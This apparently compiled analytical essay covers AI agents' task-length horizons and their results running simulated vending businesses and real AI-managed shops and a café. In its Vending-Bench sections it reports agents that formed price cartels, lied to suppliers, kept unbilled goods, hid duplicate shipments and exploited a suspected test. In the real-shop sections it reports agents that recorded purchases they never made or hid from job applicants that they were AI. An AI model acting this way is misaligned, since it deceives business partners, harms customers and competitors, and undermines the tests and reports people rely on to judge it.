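The evidence fits Ord's model only roughly. If the hourly risk of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR found 27 minutes. For Mythos Preview, Ord's model implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, but METR found 3.1 hours. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model implies, and their success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

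Success rates from real work follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Ord's formula squares the chance of success when a task is twice as long, which predicts about 21% for the longer tasks. In March, the estimates were 23% and 13%, and the formula predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

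A gentler curve predicts a higher chance of success on long projects. METR's type of curve, drawn through Mythos Preview's two horizons and extended, gives about a 12% chance of success on a task that takes a work-month and 1.7% on one that takes a work-year. Nobody has data on tasks that long, and the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of nearly 10^36, so any success rate for a year-long task is close to a guess.

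The curve may also be gentle because a few long tasks happen to suit a model very well. Those tasks would keep up its average success rate on long tasks, even if errors accumulate on all the others as Ord supposes. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, near its horizon at the time, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This explanation is less encouraging because an agent running a company can't restrict itself to the tasks that suit it.

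Whether agents can manage a year of work probably depends most on whether they can repair their errors. An agent that makes one serious error in every ten hours of work and repairs 57% of them in time would have a horizon of about 16 hours, because the other 43% are fatal. To reach a horizon of 2,000 hours without repairing any errors, it would have to make only one in about 2,900 hours, or some 17 months of full-time work. Hardly any human professional is that careful. It could also reach 2,000 hours while still making an error every ten hours, if it repaired all but one in 290. Seven more checks that each caught half of the remaining errors would be enough, because they would leave only 1/128 of the errors it now fails to repair.

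People manage long projects in much the same way, misjudging things every week and correcting most of the mistakes before they do lasting harm. METR's original paper attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so agents have been getting better at this. But the calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the error. An agent that has misunderstood its customers may misread every later complaint in the same way, and a hundred further checks by the same model might not help. Some errors also can't be fixed by the time a check finds them. A company can correct a wrong accounting entry months later but usually can't take back a bad contract.

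### From software tasks to companies

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR lists several ways in which they differ from ordinary work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. A founder deals with all of these, since a company has rivals, a finite bank balance and customers who may leave after one bad experience. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's list to argue that the measurements are almost no guide to when AI might replace human workers.

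Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measurements. METR looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If AI's horizon in business is 100 times shorter than in software but grows equally fast, it lags by 6.6 doublings, or about two to four years. Some abilities may not be growing at that rate, which would be a more serious problem than the lag. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer ran a fixed test.

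Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest measurements, from November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because it works best where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in coding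 and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, and the same would be true of choosing a market, where the result may not be known for years.

Naam compares METR's figures with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using contractors who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster, so a task that METR rates at 16 hours could take an insider less than two. That difference is enough to reconcile the two sets of figures at 50% success, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take its own staff two to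 four hours, but a three- or fourfold gap remains at 80%.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. But in October OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At these lower success rates, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had begun to give agents easier tasks. Naam has a strong case that agents are much less capable in real work than in tests, but a weaker one that they are improving slowly. If the 80% horizon starts at his figure of 16 minutes and grows at the same two doubling times, agents will complete a work-year of OpenAI's research at 80% success in early 2031 at the faster rate, or in spring 2034 at the slower.

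Even within OpenAI, success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A company needs many kinds of work done, and a single average doesn't show which ones agents would fail at badly enough to ruin the business.

A company's hours also do not add up to one long task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system for a week is a long task because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. By METR's definition, it would therefore be meaningless to treat a thousand-person firm's ten million hours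 over five years as a single task. That calculation would require 19 doublings from 16 hours and give a date between 2032 and 2037.

The longest part of the work is probably the founder's job of deciding what the company should do and remembering why. Over five years, that takes about 10,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings from 16 hours. If business were like METR's software tasks, AI would have a 50% chance of completing such a task in May 2029 at the faster rate and September 2031 at the slower. If AI's time horizon were 100 times shorter in business than in software, the dates would be about August 2031 and August 2035. These illustrative dates leave out the work of coordinating everyone else. Many agents working at once can fail in ways that a single agent would not, for instance by making conflicting promises to the same customer.

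### Who forecasts what

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated time horizons too long for METR's old tasks to measure. He used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, because earlier models' scores on such an index had predicted their horizons fairly well. Naam reports Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, the models passed Cotra's forecast of 24 hours before the end of 2026, as she had suspected they would.

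Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The table's method gives the same year. If the 50% horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches three work-weeks, or 120 hours, around spring 2027. The 80% horizon reaches that length in early 2028, so Anthropic's date is optimistic for an employer who needs reliable work.

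In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date is consistent with the length of task AI can complete doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would complete projects of three work-months with 50% success by the end of 2027 and 80% success by September 2028. If doubling takes seven months, AI wouldn't reach even 50% success until early 2029. The authors' caution is sensible, because METR's latest results suggest that AI still falls short on judgement, and a research project requires more judgement than a programming task of the same length.

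The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its dates more than once. According to Naam, its original 2025 scenario had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted an automated coder, an AI that does nearly all software development by itself, around May 2031. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the later date largely to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. In a November 2026 update, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, the group's leaders said they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. An AI that could replace a company's researchers could presumably write its software too, so this forecast implies an automated coder by the end of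 2027, about four years earlier than the December model predicted. The blogger thezvi is less confident about 2027 but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

The agreement between Anthropic, the September paper and AI Futures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because all three rely heavily on the recent pace of progress in software and AI research. If that pace is a poor guide to progress on work that nobody can score automatically, all three will be wrong in the same direction.

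## How well do AI agents run simulated businesses?

Simulated businesses test abilities that METR's software tasks leave out. The agent has a limited bank balance, bargains with suppliers, and its early mistakes can affect the business for months. By autumn 2026, the best agents could run a simulated vending machine at a profit for a full year, but they earned only about a quarter of what the test's designers think a skilled person could. When researchers gave agents 20 machines and a shared warehouse, four out of five models earned less than a simple stock-control program.

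### One vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. To buy stock, the agent searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them. If the address belonged to a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply using information about what that company sells. The agent then placed an order, and the goods arrived a few days later. A second AI, the sub-agent, filled the machine, changed the prices and collected the cash, as a human worker would.

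GPT-4o also gave each product a reference price, usual daily sales and a price elasticity, which determines how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulation adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and added random noise. The agent couldn't see these numbers and had to learn from its sales.

The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own history, or a little over 20,000 words. To remember anything older, it had to keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a database that it could search by meaning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which included its cash, any cash still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs.

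| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

These scores are dated, because the models are long outdated and Andon Labs has retired this version of the test. Four of the nine models finished with less, on average, than the $500 they started with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one.

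The human result is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from one person who played once, for five hours, with no preparation. The "worst run" column favors the human because it compares the worst of a model's five runs with the person's only run. The average net worth favors the models because the person got through only 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 and o3-mini's about 107. Per day, the person made about $5, compared with $14 for Sonnet and $4 for o3-mini. The person thought that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible, but nobody tested it with more runs.

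Most breakdowns began with a delivery. The agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine on the morning of the expected arrival date in a wholesaler's email, but the goods might not arrive until later that day, and the sub-agent reported them missing. Many agents treated this as a crisis, where a person would have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini started to describe using its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Agents rarely recovered, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did once after noticing the date on an old delivery email.

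Backlund and Petersson concluded that the models' growing input could not fully explain why they broke down. They compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token context window, the text it could take into account at once, filled up with the day on which the model stopped selling. The correlation was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

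The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. But even 0.81 would not prove that full memories cause breakdowns, since a model that sends more messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and reach its first serious mistake on earlier dates. A separate experiment, in which GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, better supports Backlund and Petersson's conclusion. Most of the failures they describe also began with a misunderstanding that the agent could have corrected by checking its stock again.

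### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the single machine but extends the task to a full year and makes the business harder to run. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change a deal after the agent has agreed to it, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted wholesalers go bankrupt and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so leftover stock doesn't count.

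Futurism reports early averages of just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. A simulated year cost $810 in usage fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so either model would have covered these fees many times over.

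The best agents no longer stall halfway through a run. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and stand out by getting good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Staying on task for months was the main difficulty in the first version of the simulation, and the leading models have largely overcome it for this small business.

AI agents still run the simulated business far from perfectly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result. The designers calculated this figure rather than measuring a person's score, so it could easily be too high or too low. Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the record scores, which have risen by $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would reach $63,000 in mid-2031. But the record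 almost doubled in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, and if it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach that figure around the end of 2027. There are too few years of data to choose between the two projections.

Newer models sometimes score worse than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a possible reason. The model suspected that it was being tested and recalled details from the original *Vending-Bench* paper, including the hidden price elasticities. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale discounts.

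The model correctly suspected that it was in a simulation. A model that detects this may take less care than it would with real money, or may exploit what it remembers about the rules. Either would make its score a poorer guide to how it would run a real machine.

### Rivals, cartels and false quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They may cooperate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each made 12% to 27% less than it had alone.

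Some agents tried to escape the price wars by fixing prices. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree to charge at least $2.15, then undercut them by charging $2.14.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

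Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers, however. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

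Lying can therefore raise an agent's score, but an agent doesn't need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of all, and Andon Labs never found it lying. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Giving up cartels doesn't explain Opus 5.5's lower score, because that score comes from solo runs, where it had no rivals to fix prices with.

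Real companies also face consequences that a one-year simulation largely leaves out. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, which helped its bank balance. A real shop that refused nearly all refunds would get bad reviews, and its customers could ask their banks to reverse the payments. People who run a cartel could face fines or prison. The simulated profits of models that cheat probably overstate what those models could earn and keep in a real business.

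### Twenty machines and a warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger business. One agent runs 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, offices and commercial sites such as hotels. It starts with 40,000 yuan (about $5,700), chooses from 1,372 products and has 180 simulated days to increase its net assets, meaning cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost.

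The physical work takes time and money. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, where each unit costs 0.03 yuan a day to store. Staff can fill machines only on working days, and each machine they visit costs a flat 35 yuan for the day. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and the fine for selling an expired item is 1,000 yuan. The agent therefore has to decide which machines staff should visit, what to send to each and how much to order in advance.

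Shi and colleagues built their model of customers from six months of sales records for 99 real machines. The simulated customers are more likely to buy from a full machine, and their response to price depends on the type of site. The simulation's price elasticities run from 2.4 to 3.5, so a price 10% above the reference makes a product 20–28% less attractive. In a test on eight weeks of sales not used to build the model, its predicted total volume was within 0.7% of the actual figure. Its forecasts for a single machine in a single week were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for simply assuming that recent sales would continue. The researchers did not check the price responses against real data, so an agent's pricing results are less trustworthy than its stocking results.

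The comparison program contains no AI. It uses the newsvendor rule, a classic formula for deciding how much to stock when demand is uncertain:

chance of meeting all demand = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

Here *u* is the profit lost on each missed sale and *o* is the loss on each unsold item. If a drink earns two yuan when it sells and loses half a yuan when it doesn't, the seller should stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks each site weekly and tries small price changes to see which increase profit.

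| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Shelf space in use | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Stock-control program | 211 | Not applicable | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% | 0.60% |

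Every run ended with more than the initial 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, while the other four models did not beat it in any of their 12. Shi and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which leads Vending-Bench 2, so these four models' failures are weak evidence about the strongest models. Still, making a profit seems to be a low standard for a simulated business, since a few fixed rules can multiply the starting capital by five.

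DeepSeek ranks first in the researchers' comparison of earnings per dollar of usage fees. An owner would still choose GPT-6.1 Sol, because although its fees were about $240 a run, against $3 for DeepSeek, it earned about 175,000 yuan (some $25,000) more.

The weaker agents had trouble matching warehouse stock to what the machines needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but it left a machine empty on a quarter of all site-days, often while the warehouse held suitable products. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked by sending staff too often. It once paid for a second visit to a campus machine to add four items, though the machine had earned only 5.14 yuan since the day before. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that it had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse.

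Even GPT-6.1 Sol made costly mistakes. It could have matched local demand about 7% better by moving its existing product selections between sites, while the program could have improved its match by less than 3% this way. GPT-6.1 Sol also set the worst prices of any model, which cost it 30 yuan per machine per day compared with the best available prices. That would add up to nearly 110,000 yuan over the whole run, if customers really responded to prices as the simulation assumes.

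The agents did not clearly improve with experience. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165 and found that daily growth in assets had slowed in 13 of the 15 runs, and for every model when its runs were averaged. Several agents had become better at one part of the job, such as avoiding waste. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher storage and visiting costs offset most of the gain. The season and the state of the warehouse also differed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

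GLM-5.3-Flash made a more telling mistake, which it repeated after correcting it once. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. The system rejected the orders, and the agent sent all three units to one site instead. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

Every agent ran the same 20 machines, so it is still unclear how performance changes with the size of the business. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model one machine, then five, then 20, and compare its results with the program's at each size.

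### From a vending machine to a billion dollars

Other researchers have simulated different kinds of shop. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, RetailBench simulates a supermarket with ageing stock and limited cash, and MerchantBench simulates an online seller who learns the results of some decisions much later than others. E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online stores, which share their stock and receive customers' payments after a delay. These tests add realistic complications, but the businesses are still tiny, and none of the tests gives one agent more than the 20 sites in AutoVend.

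Astra made about $15,000 in profit over its simulated year, and $1 billion is about 67,000 times that. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on AutoVend, extended to a full year at seven yuan to the dollar, is about $78,000, which lowers the ratio to about 13,000. These ratios use profits, while Byrnes's criterion concerns revenue. Even with revenue figures, the ratios would not measure how far AI is from meeting the criterion, because GPT-6.1 Sol earned five times as much as Astra largely by starting with 20 machines and 11 times the cash, which the test's designers provided.

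One machine can also serve only a limited number of customers. If Andon Labs' estimate of $63,000 for a skilled person running Astra's machine is about right, $1 billion is still 16,000 times as much. By that estimate, better management could raise Astra's result only about fourfold, and the rest of the gap to $1 billion comes from the size of the business.

An owner could not close the gap by starting 67,000 copies of the agent either. Each copy would need a location with enough customers, and other vending companies already hold many of the good ones. In the Arena, by contrast, all the rivals start on the same day with the same $500, and none has a famous brand or a long contract with a railway station. A company with that many machines would also need thousands of workers. In AutoVend, staff are available every working day for a fixed fee, so the agent never has to recruit anyone, settle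 a dispute or notice that a manager is stealing. It also needs no licences, pays no taxes and has no regulator to satisfy when it enters a new market.

The simulated agents also sell products that other people invented. A founder usually has to find something that customers want and can't already get. A simulation can hardly test this, because its designers would have to know how people would respond to a product that doesn't exist yet. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tries to test it with real customers, and at least eight of the AIs' businesses have lost money.

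As a business grows from one vending machine to a thousand employees, the founder's work shifts from buying soda and setting prices to mostly hiring, raising money and deciding which parts of the business to expand or close. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent does much the same job all year. It can't use its profits to open a second machine, so its score gives no evidence of whether it would know when to expand or how to pay for it.

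## How close have real companies come?

AI agents have done much worse in real businesses than in simulated ones. In November 2026, seven months after it opened, a Stockholm café managed by an AI was making fewer than ten sales on most days. People have also used AI to build companies with hardly any employees, one of which reported hundreds of millions of dollars in yearly sales. The café tests what an AI can do when it makes the decisions, while that company tests how few employees a business needs when its founder can use AI and hire other firms.

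### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an attempt to have an AI run a real shop for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge and told it to make a profit. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails never reached a real supplier.

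Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but bad at selling them at a profit, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

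Claudius also had a breakdown like those in the first vending simulations. On March 31, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or why it ended.

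The experiment went better over the rest of the year. According to Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, Claudius got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, one of the most effective changes. Claudius opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared.

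Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive, and notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. This is a bad sign for companies in which AIs supervise one another. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

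It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver that made some of the metal cubes profitable, and employees were getting tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the cost of running the models was deducted from the shop's profits.

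People were also still rescuing the business. Anthropic withheld the means to pay, so Claudius had to check with a human before each purchase. In three other cases, people stepped in as Byrnes's angels do. An employee stopped the agents from signing a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Another stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The organisers had to take back control when Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic concludes that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", only part of which was physical work.

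Outside Anthropic, the results were worse. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Together they sold a little over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each, and none made a meaningful profit even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

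The report's most expensive example began with a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. The agent sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. By its own count, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It noticed the problem only after a customer asked whether it could afford the sale. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders, which avoided most of the losses, but a shop couldn't count on ordinary customers to accept the cancellations.

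Another agent, acting as chief executive, depended on Andon Labs' staff to pay refunds by hand. When the staff did not respond for about half an hour, the agent repeatedly declared a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in its notes and created many useless tasks. A human manager would probably have told the customers to wait.

These office machines were an odd test of business ability. They had a captive market and free space, which made the job easier. But customers at every site, many of whom work on AI, tried to trick the agents several times a day, which happens in few shops. An agent that gave a PlayStation to a determined reporter might still do reasonably well with customers who aren't trying to trick it, such as those in a hospital.

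By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that the vending machine at Anthropic worked so well that he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no sales figures to support this in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Andon Labs' own estimate of what a skilled person could earn from its simulated machine suggests that humans could do much better.

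The same article describes a new test in which about 25 journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo was harder to fool than its predecessors. It refused requests for firearms and did not fall for a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference. Running a company requires handling many things at once, and Petersson said that his agents are very good with a single task but get overwhelmed by "a hundred things in parallel".

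### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They told Luna to manage the shop and its two human employees. They say they care less about the shop's profits than about learning where such an agent fails.

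Luna did much of the work of opening a shop. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says Luna found contractors and painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It chose the stock and interviewed job applicants, but did not always tell them it was an AI. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours.

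The shop was soon about $13,000 down, and Luna calculated that it would break even at roughly $500 a day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop was still losing money in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited that month, when $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of the AI.

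Luna's break-even figure of $500 a day was probably too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and a clerk working an eight-hour shift at San Francisco's minimum wage, which is above $19 an hour, costs at least another $150. That would leave less than $100 for the goods and everything else. If the shop pays half the selling price for its stock, which is common for gifts, it would need over $800 a day in sales to cover stock, rent and one clerk.

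The $40,000 fall in Luna's budget probably understates the loss as well. Five months of rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers at the minimum wage would cost over $30,000 more, for a total of about $70,000 before stock, decoration or AI. A shop with few customers could hardly have earned the difference, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills from other funds.

It is also unclear how much Luna manages. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters, although Petersson describes his businesses as having no human decision-makers. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted.

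One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a coaster that is actually an electrical cover in the floor. He still calls Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible when staff need time off. His judgement may be keeping the shop going in ways that Luna's records would not show, so it is hard to credit Luna even with what goes well.

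Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona hires staff and orders supplies. By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the spending was on one-time costs, so at that point the café might still have recovered.

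It did not recover. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that sales are very low and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Even at only $5 each, eight sales bring in $40, and a token bill of that size every day would come to nearly $15,000 a year, about 18 times the fees for GPT-6 Astra's simulated year with a vending machine. A real café probably costs more to manage because the AI has far more to do, such as answering phone calls, directing staff and handling questions from suppliers.

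Mona made some mistakes because it didn't know what the kitchen was like. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf for customers to see, and one told AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*. Mona did better with officials, and the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, though Andon Labs' own staff may have helped.

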